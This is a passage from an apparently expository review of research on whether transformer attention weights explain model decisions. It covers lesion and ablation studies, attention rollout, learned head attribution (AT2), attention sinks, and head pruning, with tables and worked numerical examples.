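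Next they removed positions in descending order of attention weight and counted how many removals it took to flip the decision. They compared this with a random order and with an order based on gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. The attention and gradient orders can differ because a position may have a large weight but a vector that favours no particular class. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order but more than the gradient order. Sixteen of the models had a network that mixed information between positions before the attention layer. In each of these, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

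Many decisions did not change until the experimenters had removed most of the positions, even in texts of a hundred words or more. This is weak evidence against attention, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which may be enough to classify it. No order of removal could then flip the decision quickly. Comparing orders gives better evidence, because the text is equally redundant in each case. But the comparison counts against attention mainly as a way of choosing sets of positions. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the single position with the most attention flipped more decisions than removing the one gradients ranked highest.

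Serrano and Smith also varied how far information could travel before it reached the attention layer. Decisions flipped much sooner when each vector drew only on its close neighbours than when a recurrent network read the whole text. They flipped sooner still when no information passed between positions. In that case, attention ranked positions about as well as gradients did, or better.

### Rival weights need a rival model

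Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention correlated poorly with the other measures of importance, but they objected on two grounds to the argument from alternative weights.

Their logical objection was that finding another explanation does not refute the first. People who use attention maps usually offer them as an explanation of an answer, not as the only one. Alternatives are also bound to exist, because the classifier reduces each review to a single number. The average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 tokens, and countless ways of weighting 179 numbers give the same total.

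They also objected that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights from the hidden vectors, and that it learned to do so together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, and nothing guaranteed that any one attention layer could produce them all. To count as a rival explanation, the weights would have to come from a model that computes them itself and still gives the right answers across the dataset.

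Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained such models. If *b* is the original model and *a* the adversary, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, which training reduces. The second measures how far their attention weights diverge, which training increases, and *λ* sets the balance. Training did produce a rival on IMDB reviews, where an adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 and still had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) On the diabetes task, F1 held at 0.775 up to a divergence of about 0.41 but fell to 0.690 at 0.65. The text-by-text search had therefore made the weights seem freer to vary than they are, although Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that they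 do vary.

They also tested how much the classifiers needed attention. Forcing equal weights on all positions lowered F1, on a scale of 100, by less than half a point for news articles and less than a point for newsgroup posts. Attention could explain little in these two tasks, so they dropped both. They then trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It already varied widely for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights there was less surprising.

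Their last test examined the attention weights outside the model. They trained a simple classifier that reads each word in isolation, and made it combine the words using weights taken from elsewhere.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, its own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
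| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier on every task, and helped more than weights it learned itself, so they are clearly not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks.

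But a word can be informative about a film review without being the word that led a particular model to its answer. The test shows that attention picks out words from which *a* classifier can work out the answer, which reflects the reviews as much as the recurrent model. The adversary's own recurrent network scored 0.905 on IMDB using weights of this kind, while the word-by-word model scored only 0.700 with them. Most likely the recurrent network had moved information to the positions it attended to, where a model that reads words in isolation could not use it. If so, the adversary's weights may have been a fair guide to the positions the adversary used, even though they failed the test.

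### What remains of the dispute

Both sides accept the weak correlation, at least for recurrent classifiers. The argument that attention explains nothing because other weights would give the same answer is too general, but it supports a narrower claim. If shuffling a trained model's attention weights leaves its answer unchanged, the answer did not depend on those particular weights, even if the model could not have produced the shuffled ones. A lesion does not have to put a network into a state it could reach by itself, although unnatural states carry their own risks.

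A rival model trained as an adversary has different parameters from the original, and each may depend on the positions it attends to, so the existence of one is little evidence that the other's attention weights are misleading. A more damaging case is a model whose attention weights don't show what it depends on. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe work by Danish Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to give little attention to certain forbidden words while still demonstrably relying on them.

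Bastings and Filippova also point out that classification may be a poor task for testing attention. Random weights barely hurt text classifiers, but equal weights seriously degrade translation, where the model must find the right source word for each word it writes. They conclude that a developer who wants to know which words mattered should use methods built for that, such as gradients or removing words, because these follow the whole path from a word to the answer. But they warn that removing a word produces an unusual text, and the model may respond to that rather than to the loss of the word.

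### Whether attention can change on its own

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) reject the experiments on more basic grounds. They draw on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which requires a surgical intervention that changes one variable while holding the other relevant ones fixed. They argue that attention is the last stage of a long computation, and that the 2019 experiments altered it without controlling the layers before it. They conclude that attention weights cannot give a causal explanation of what a network does.

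This claim is too strong. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights, every hidden vector *h<sub>t</sub>* stayed the same, so any change in the output had to come from the weights. Experiments on brains allow far less control. Grimsley and colleagues also hold that surgical intervention is impossible on a cause that acts only through other variables. By that standard, MT could not explain a monkey's judgement of motion either, because its signals reach the eyes only through other areas. The weights must sum to 1, though, so an experimenter can intervene only on the whole set.

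More recent studies use such interventions routinely. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that read images and text, uses activation patching on single heads, which cuts a head off from whatever normally determines its output. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) changes only the attention. It examines models that take extra internal steps over an image before they answer, and selects questions they answer correctly only with those steps. It then removes the steps and imposes their attention pattern when the model answers, keeping the total weight on the image constant. As a control, it uses a pattern that is just as concentrated but falls on random places. Changing the distribution of attention brought back some of the correct answers, but even an ideal pattern recovered only 49% to 60% of them, so attention accounted for only part of the benefit.

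Grimsley and colleagues make a stronger case when they describe the relation between input words and attention weights as unstable. An experimenter can change the weight on a position in isolation, but that position may no longer represent the word that appears there.

### When a position no longer stands for its word

Deleting a word is a different lesion from erasing its position, because other positions may already contain information about the word. A classifier that still works without the position may therefore fail without the word. Jain and Wallace deleted words, while Serrano and Smith erased positions.

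In a transformer, the mixing builds up layer by layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) using BERT, a 12-layer transformer in which every position can draw on the whole text. They used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to the vector at each position. After the first layer, a position's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of its vector. This fell to 14.4% by the sixth layer and 10.7% by the last. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the position's own in 30% of cases.

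A late vector still identifies its original word, however, even though most of its content comes from other words. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the original word from the last layer's vectors, and picked the closest match among the words in the text. This was right for 93% of tokens. Being able to recover a word from a vector does not mean that a head attending there uses that word.

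Mixing greatly changes how well attention predicts a lesion's effect. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to decide from sentence openings such as "the key to the cabinets" whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They compared this change with the attention each word received, averaged over heads, from the position the model uses for its answer. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the next five.

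They proposed a correction called attention rollout, which traces the weights back through the layers. Suppose the answer position gives a weight of 0.9 to "cabinets" in the second layer, but the vector at the "cabinets" position is already 60% "key" and 40% "cabinets". Multiplying the weights along each path gives "key" 0.54 and "cabinets" 0.36, so "key" now ranks higher. The full method also assumes that half of each vector passes through each layer unchanged. With rollout, the correlation rose to 0.71 by the last layer.

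The improvement did not carry over well to a larger model trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, where raw attention and rollout both correlated with gradients at only about 0.1. Rollout also treats an attention weight as the share of information that passes, regardless of the value vector's length. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) describes several later measures that take that length into account.

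Even at a single layer, different weights can produce exactly the same output. Suppose three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. One attention map would highlight the middle word and the other would play it down, yet the rest of the network receives the same number. Real value vectors have many components, which makes such coincidences harder, but a long enough text always allows them. If *T* is the matrix of what each position passes on, and *A* the matrix of weights, the weights can change by any *Ã* for which

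$$(A + \tilde{A})\,T = A\,T$$

Brunner and colleagues prove that such changes exist, with all weights still positive and summing to 1, whenever the text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has components. In BERT that means any text of 66 tokens or more.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) qualifies the result much as Wiegreffe and Pinter qualified the earlier one. The proof lets the weights vary freely, but a transformer has to compute them from queries and keys of limited size, which rules out many of the alternatives. The paper also proposes altered transformers that classify texts just as well and whose weights are easier to determine from a head's output.

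### Learning how far to trust each head

Unlike the 2019 classifiers, a transformer has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights, and researchers often average them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) did this for a model told not to use a particular word. The averaged attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages don't explain why the model sometimes failed, but a few heads might still have behaved differently, since averaging over many heads would hide the difference.

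Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use lesions to find out which heads are worth reading. Their method, AT2, scores each piece of the input by how much it influenced the model's response. The score of piece *i* is

$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(i)$$

where *a<sub>h</sub>(i)* is the attention that head *h* gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the response, and *θ<sub>h</sub>* is a learned coefficient for that head.

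To learn the coefficients, the group took 2,000 training examples and made 32 ablations of each. In each ablation, they hid a random half or so of the tokens and recorded the probability of the original response. They then trained the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens tracked those probabilities as closely as possible. Each hidden token is hidden from every head in every layer, so no other position can pick up its information. The ablations are therefore lesions of words, and they avoid a problem with erasing a position in a late layer, where information from different words has already mixed.

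In one example, a model uses a report of an American football game to identify a kicker's shortest field goal as 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals. Two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. A plain average of the heads' attention weights counts all three heads equally.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three small language models with new examples. They removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how far the probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients on both tests. It came close to a method that needs much more computation because it runs many ablations for each response and fits a separate model to them. Averaged attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini,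 but AT2 still worked. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of a single run, while direct ablation, which removes pieces of text, needs at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. On these figures, AT2 takes less computation overall after roughly 2,000 responses. Direct ablation is better for explaining only a handful.

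The group also used the scores to select passages in a question-answering task where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant. When they kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again, its answers improved more than when they chose the passages with 32 direct ablations.

Attention weights contain information about which words matter, but ablations were needed to identify which heads' weights are informative. AT2 starts training with the same coefficient for every head, which amounts to averaging their attention, and all of its improvement over that average comes from the ablations. A high coefficient means that a head attends to words whose removal changes the response. It doesn't show that the head itself affects the response, because those words may act through other heads. Testing the head's own effect would require removing it.

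AT2 also adds up the pieces' separate effects and leaves out interactions between them. If the text states a fact twice and only removing both statements changes the answer, no sum of fixed scores can express this. Another limit, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, is that attention helps the model predict its whole range of possible next words. A model that is about equally likely to produce "cat" or "dog" will probably attend to the evidence for both, and the weights will not separate the evidence for the word it produces.

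## Heavy attention to the first token

In many language models, most of the attention goes to a token that carries no information about the text, usually the first token, a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker that is identical in every text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured this in the Llama 3.1 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46% of the heads gave BOS an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

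Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, adds that a token must also contribute little to count as a sink. In BERT the sinks are mostly markers that separate sentences, and in vision models they are often patches of plain background.

Lesion results range from a small improvement to complete collapse, depending on the model and what the experimenter removes. They don't consistently support what a map of these heads would suggest, which is that the model relies mainly on BOS.

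### Why softmax encourages sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS, the first token. In this head, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest, so the head adds a lot to the running sum after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

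To illustrate the default with invented scores, suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the ordinary ones all score 0. If BOS also scored 0, every token would get a weight of 0.001, and the head would add an average of the whole text to each position. If BOS scored 10 instead, its weight would be *e*<sup>10</sup> / (*e*<sup>10</sup> + 999), or 0.96, and the head would add little of the text. If an apostrophe then scored 14, its weight would be 0.98 and the weight of BOS would fall below 0.02.

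The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so the vector for BOS in a given layer is the same whatever text follows. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it scores highly against almost any query. The effect is much as if the model had added a constant to the first token's score. The first token's value vector is also short.

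If sinks exist because a head has no other way to add nothing, giving it another way should remove them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model with 15 billion parameters whose designers multiplied each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, after the softmax, so that the head could output almost nothing regardless of where it attended. The first token received 4.8% of the attention in the model trained with the gate, compared with 46.7% without it. The gated model also did slightly better on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so transformers probably don't need sinks themselves.

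Barbero and colleagues propose a reason why adding nothing is useful. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, and over many layers the vectors can become too alike to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. This should be worse in longer texts, so they trained small models, of about 120 million parameters, on passages of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token passages developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer passages developed many more. The result fits their explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that longer passages contain more tokens that a head needs to ignore.

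### A token's share of the output

The output of a head is a sum with one term per token, so it is possible to work out how much of the output each token supplies. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, do this with some simple geometry. Write *u<sub>j</sub>* for the projected value of token *j*, which is its value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. The token's term in the sum is then the arrow *A<sub>ij</sub>u<sub>j</sub>*, and the arrows placed end to end lead to the head's output at position *i*, *h<sub>i</sub>*. Only the part of an arrow that runs along *h<sub>i</sub>* takes the sum any further in that direction. To get this part, take the dot product of the arrow with *h<sub>i</sub>* and divide by the length of *h<sub>i</sub>*. Dividing by that length once more turns it into a share of the whole:

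$$c_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\, u_j \cdot h_i}{\|h_i\|^2} = A_{ij} \times \frac{\|u_j\|}{\|h_i\|} \times \cos(u_j, h_i)$$

A token's contribution is thus its attention weight, times the relative size of its projected value, times its alignment with the output. The contributions sum to 1, since the arrows sum to *h<sub>i</sub>*. A contribution is negative if the token's projected value is at more than 90 degrees to the output. At exactly 90 degrees, even a token with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing.

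Raw attention uses only the first of the three factors, the weight. Kobayashi and colleagues earlier proposed what is now called value-weighted attention, which multiplies the weight by the length of the projected value but ignores its direction. In most of their experiments, Cunningham and Muça Cirone replace *h<sub>i</sub>* with the combined output of all the heads in the layer, to account for heads reinforcing or opposing one another.

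In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 0.708 of the attention on average but supplies only 0.142 of the output. The paper gives the same figures for a model with 3 billion parameters, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the figures are 0.632 and 0.243, so the gap is smaller but still large.

Differences in attention weight account for 45% of the variance in the other tokens' contributions, compared with 8% for the first token. Multiplying the weight by the length of the projected value raises the 45% to 58%, while multiplying the weight by the alignment instead raises it to 83%. These fits only break the contributions down into their own factors, so a lesion is needed to show that the contributions matter to the model's predictions.

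### A worked example

Suppose a head attends to three tokens, and consider its effect on the logit of the correct answer instead of on its own output. The first token is a sink with a weight of 0.90. The other two have weights of 0.08 and 0.02. At full weight the three tokens would add 0.05, 5.0 and 0.5 to the logit, so the head adds

$$0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.08 \times 5.0 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.045 + 0.400 + 0.010 = 0.455$$

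The result of removing a token from this head depends on the method. Zeroing the token's value vector only deletes one term from the sum, while blocking attention to the token also increases the other attention weights.

| Token | Attention weight | Adds to the logit | Head's total with the value zeroed | Head's total with attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.410 | 4.100 |
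| Second | 0.08 | 0.400 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.445 | 0.454 |

Zeroing the first token's value lowers the output by 0.045, while zeroing the second's lowers it by 0.40. By this test the second token matters about nine times as much, although its attention weight is less than a tenth as large. Blocking attention to each token instead reverses the ranking. The first token contributes almost nothing to the output directly, but blocking attention to it increases the other two weights tenfold, to 0.80 and 0.20, and raises the output to 4.1.

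The rise is not an improvement, even though it favours the right answer here. The head's effect at this position is now nine times its normal size, and in another text the second token might favour a wrong answer. The choice of lesion hardly matters for the second and third tokens, because removing either one leaves little weight to redistribute.

### Removal tests with and without sinks

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure by zeroing projected values in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In every layer, they ranked the tokens by their average contribution to later positions, then zeroed the values of a chosen fraction of them, starting from the top of the ranking. They also ran the test starting from the bottom. They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. If the measure tracks importance well,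 zeroing the top-ranked tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and zeroing the bottom-ranked tokens should raise it very little.

On school mathematics problems, the contribution measure did better than raw and value-weighted attention in both tests, for every model and at every removal rate. Adding the length of the projected value to raw attention improved the results, and adding its direction improved them further. The measures ranked in the same order on educational web pages. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only the tokens with the highest contributions also preserved question-answering accuracy better than keeping those ranked highest by the other measures.

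But these main tests exclude sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not remove BOS or any token whose vector pointed in almost exactly the same direction as BOS's, because they wanted to know which tokens matter for meaning. In an appendix, they allowed these tokens to be removed too. Removing the tokens with the most raw attention then made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contributions did more gradual damage.

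The experimenters conclude that raw attention mistakes sinks for critical tokens, which is an odd conclusion because removing the sinks destroys the model's performance. The main test counts a larger rise in perplexity in a measure's favour, and by that standard raw attention wins this version. The contribution measure is better for identifying which words supply content, as the main tests support, but poor for identifying which tokens can safely be removed. In Qwen3-8B, for example, most of the measures ranked the model's several sinks as unimportant, and performance fell early when the experimenters removed tokens from the bottom of the ranking.

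The collapse is consistent with the worked example, in which zeroing the sink's value had an effect of only 0.045, because that example covered one head and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. Zeroing the value in the earliest layers may also prevent the first token from becoming a sink in later layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so the lesion removes everything that attention adds to its vector. If it did not become a sink, the later heads would have to put their weight elsewhere, as they do when attention to the sink is blocked.

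### Dropping the token and pruning the heads

Deleting BOS from the text has much the same effect as blocking it in every head at once. Barbero and colleagues deleted it from the input of small models that were always trained with BOS as the first token. The share of heads whose average weight on the first token was at least 0.3 fell from 91% to almost zero. The models' average loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, or from about 15 to about 1,900 in perplexity.

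Other models were trained without this fixed marker, and their loss was nearly the same with BOS (2.69) as without it (2.70). In both cases, about 65% of the heads used whatever token came first as a sink. So a model needs the sink it learned to use, which doesn't have to be BOS. Part of the damage in the first group could come from unfamiliar input, since those models had never been given a text that began without BOS.

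Experience with long texts suggests that unfamiliarity is not the full explanation. To save memory, engineers sometimes let a model keep only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that this works until the first few tokens drop out, when perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens in memory returns perplexity to its earlier level, though those tokens carry almost no information about the text.

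By contrast, removing heads that attend to the sink is often harmless. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) scored each head by the average attention it gave to BOS while the model answered multiple-choice questions. They then removed one head at a time. Removing a high-scoring head made almost no difference to accuracy, while the effect of removing a low-scoring head varied more and was sometimes substantial. The main exceptions were in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where removing heads from high-scoring layers occasionally reduced accuracy.

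They then pruned many heads together, starting with those that scored highest. The table gives their results before and after pruning. The multiple-choice column is the average accuracy on eight tests, and the last column is accuracy on mathematics problems that require a written-out solution.

| Model and share pruned | Perplexity | Multiple choice | Written mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 12.5% | 10.21 → 11.27 | 0.648 → 0.641 | 0.392 → 0.263 |
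| Qwen3-4B, 12.5% | 17.31 → 19.87 | 0.649 → 0.643 | 0.861 → 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 12.5% | 7.71 → 11.25 | 0.673 → 0.669 | 0.491 → 0.445 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25% | 7.71 → 20.55 | 0.673 → 0.631 | – |

With 12.5% of its heads pruned, Gemma-3-4B lost less than one percentage point on multiple choice. Pruning the same share by the size of the weights lowered its average to 0.543, so the choice of heads mattered. The results for Llama-3.1-8B at 25% are weaker. Perplexity almost tripled, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 0.653 to 0.524. A rival method that also uses the strength of the heads' inputs kept perplexity at 10.75 but had a lower multiple-choice average, 0.572.

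Even at 12.5%, the multiple-choice tests missed a good deal of damage. Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its accuracy on written mathematics, and Gemma-3-4B lost a third. Written problems are probably a more sensitive test because they take many steps to solve, and an early mistake can make everything after it wrong. Calling these heads redundant as a group is therefore too strong, even if most of them are dispensable for choosing between four answers.

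The findings on tokens and heads are compatible, as Sok and colleagues recognise. Pruning a head that puts most of its weight on a short value vector removes only a small output and leaves every other head as it was. Dropping the first token leaves all the heads in place but removes the position that kept their outputs small, so heads that would have added almost nothing now add content from the rest of the text. In the terms that Otchy and colleagues used for the songbird area Nif, the first token's role is permissive, meaning that the model's other parts depend on it but get no information about the text from it.

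### Heads that are quiet only some of the time

A head that attends to the sink in one kind of text may affect the model's predictions in another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) examines one head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. On Wikipedia text, the head attends mostly to the first token, and zeroing its output hardly changes the loss. On GitHub code, it attends to other tokens, and zeroing it clearly hurts the model's predictions. Sok and colleagues measured their scores on multiple-choice questions, so some of the heads they pruned may have been dormant there but active in written mathematics.

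In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by choosing heads separately for each input. They compared 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models. Some used attention weights, some the lengths of value vectors and some the length of the head's output. They zeroed the heads each method picked and measured accuracy on MMLU.

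On average, more than 12% of the heads could be zeroed while accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a short output compared with other heads in its layer. This measure ranked first in 8 of the models and among the top three in 13. Attention to the first token missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% of the total, partly because a head can also produce a small output by attending to several tokens with short value vectors. Heavy attention to the first token is thus one common reason for a small output, and measuring the output directly also detects heads whose output is small for other reasons.

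### Where the freed attention goes

In the worked example, blocking the sink did harm because its weight passed to tokens with large effects. If its weight of 0.90 had passed to a second sink that also had a full-weight effect of 0.05, the total would have stayed at 0.455. Models that read both images and text provide a real case of this.

These models turn an image into a series of tokens, one for each patch, and a few patches often receive a large share of the attention whatever the question is. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found that the keys of these patches point in the same direction as the key of the text sink. When they copied the text sink's key onto eight random patches, those patches received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. Random keys of the same length received at most 9%, so the direction of the key is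 enough to make a patch a sink.

They then removed the sinks by moving that component of each patch's key to the typical value for the image, without changing the queries or values. In four models, most of the freed attention returned to the text sink, whose share of the attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The patches had held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image in the layers where they were strongest, but had supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

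The attention maps changed far more than the answers did. Before the edit, the most attended patch in these four models never lay on the object the question was about. Afterwards, it did in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The object received no more attention than before, but irrelevant patches no longer outranked it.

Gemma-4 models do not fit this pattern. Most of their layers can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so a large image pushes the text sink out of reach, and a few image patches become sinks instead. These patches have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the attention output in the layers where they act as sinks. Editing their keys changed the models' predictions much more. A patch can therefore have a sink's key and receive a sink's attention while the model still depends on the information it passes on.

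*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found a similar division of roles in a model that also handles sound. Switching off the vector components that mark a sink at only the main sink token reduced the model's score to zero on every measure in a benchmark. Doing the same at a randomly chosen visual sink left performance close to normal.

How much a model depends on its sinks also varies with how it generates text. Some language models, called diffusion models, refine a whole passage over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), their sinks move or vanish from one round to the next, and masking the strongest ones causes only minor losses.

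### Passive store or active suppressor

Most accounts treat an attention sink as a passive store for a head's unneeded attention. On this view, the sink's value vector matters only because it is short, so replacing it with zeros should do no harm. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sink actively suppresses other tokens because its value vector points against theirs.

Measurements of the direction of the sink's value vector are fairly consistent. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head, and its cosine with them was about −0.1 to −0.2. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report a cosine of about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the other tokens' projected values had a cosine of about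 +0.2 with one another.

Such small angles can matter when a head spreads a little weight over many tokens. Suppose the ordinary vectors have a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with each other, and the sink's vector has a length of 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. The average of many ordinary vectors then has a length of √0.2, or 0.45, because their differences cancel and their shared direction remains. If the sink's weight is 5/6, the ordinary tokens together contribute 0.45 / 6, or 0.075, in that direction. The sink's vector has a component of 0.089 in the opposite direction, and 5/6 of that is also 0.075, so the two contributions cancel exactly, even though no single ordinary token has a noticeable weight. Setting the sink's value to zero restores the contribution of 0.075.

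Cunningham and Muça Cirone offer two pieces of evidence that this happens in practice. One is that a head's output is shortest when the sink's weight is well below 1, whereas a passive store should make the output shrink steadily until the sink has all the attention. But a minimum below 1 shows only that the sink's value is not zero, not that the sink works by opposition. With the numbers above, the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.75. If the sink's vector were at right angles to the shared direction and opposed nothing, the minimum would still be below 1, at 0.83.

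The other is a lesion, in which they scaled down the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, where sinks occur, and measured perplexity on 128 passages. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. Heads with weak outputs had pointed away from the shared direction, but they pointed along it once the vector was zero.

This rules out the purely passive view for that model, at least as an account of the value vector. It leaves open why the vector matters. Since BOS has the same value in every text, a head that attends to it adds nearly the same small vector each time, and later layers may have adapted to receiving it. Zeroing would then do harm even if no cancellation took place. Mean ablation can't settle the question, because the average of a constant vector is the vector itself. An experimenter could instead delete only the component that opposes the other tokens.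 If the vector matters because of cancellation, this should do nearly as much damage as zeroing the whole vector.

The same lesion had little effect in a model that controls a robot. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, studied a system that plans 50 small movements at a time, with one token for each. Earlier researchers had called the first and last of these tokens sinks because they attracted extra attention. Zheng and colleagues found that these two tokens had value vectors of ordinary length and added more than average to the output, but blocking or zeroing them changed the robot's success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Replacing their values with ones from another situation lowered success by 3.2 to 7.2 points, while the same replacement at two tokens near the start of the plan lowered it by 28.4. The comparison is not fully matched, because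 the robot carries out only the first five movements of each plan, so the last token never leads directly to an action.

BOS was the token that did look like a sink, with high attention and a short value vector. Zeroing its value raised the success rate by 13.2 points in one run and by 6.0 in another. The result comes from one trained model on five tasks, and the second estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. If the effect is real, the sink's value does affect this model, as the active view requires, but it lowers the robot's success rate.

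## Heads that others replace when removed

Removing a head that attends mostly to the first token often changes little, because the head was adding little. Other parts of the model can also make up for a lost head, so removing even one that attends to exactly the right word can change little. Researchers have studied this compensation most closely in a small language model that completes a sentence about Mary and John.

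### Heads that follow grammar

In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT whose attention follows grammar. One linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and another linked pronouns to the people they stood for, such as "her" to "lawyer". The same year, two other groups tested how many heads a transformer needs, using designs that Kadem and Zheng describe. Paul Michel and colleagues zeroed heads individually in trained models and found that most of BERT's 144 heads made little difference. Elena Voita and colleagues gave each head a switch that the model could learn to turn off, and added a training penalty for keeping heads on. Both groups could remove most heads without a catastrophic drop in performance.

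Michel's test shows what a trained model loses when one head is removed. Voita's test removes heads while the model is still training, so the remaining heads can learn to do what the removed ones did. Neither result shows that the removable heads had no function before.

More recently, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) chose heads by their attention and then tested them as a group in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*. They used text in which linguists had marked the grammatical links between words. In "He sat on the chair", one link joins "sat" to "chair" and another joins "chair" to "on". The researchers also counted the two-step path from "sat" to "on" through "chair". For every head, they noted which word received the most attention from each word, and how often that pair matched a link or path.

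The best head in GPT-2 XL matched 71% of the verb–preposition paths but only 41% of the verb–noun links. A preposition often comes right after its verb, so a head that always attends to the previous word would score well on verb–preposition paths. When neighbouring words were excluded, the best head still matched 57%.

They then took the top 10% of heads for each pattern, about 120 of the model's 1,200, and spread each head's attention evenly over every token except the first. The first token kept its original weight, so the attention sink stayed in place. They tested the model on telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and on predicting a word that depends on a longer passage.

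| Heads flattened in GPT-2 XL | Grammar test, points lost | Word prediction, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Best for verb–noun links | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Best for verb–preposition paths | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

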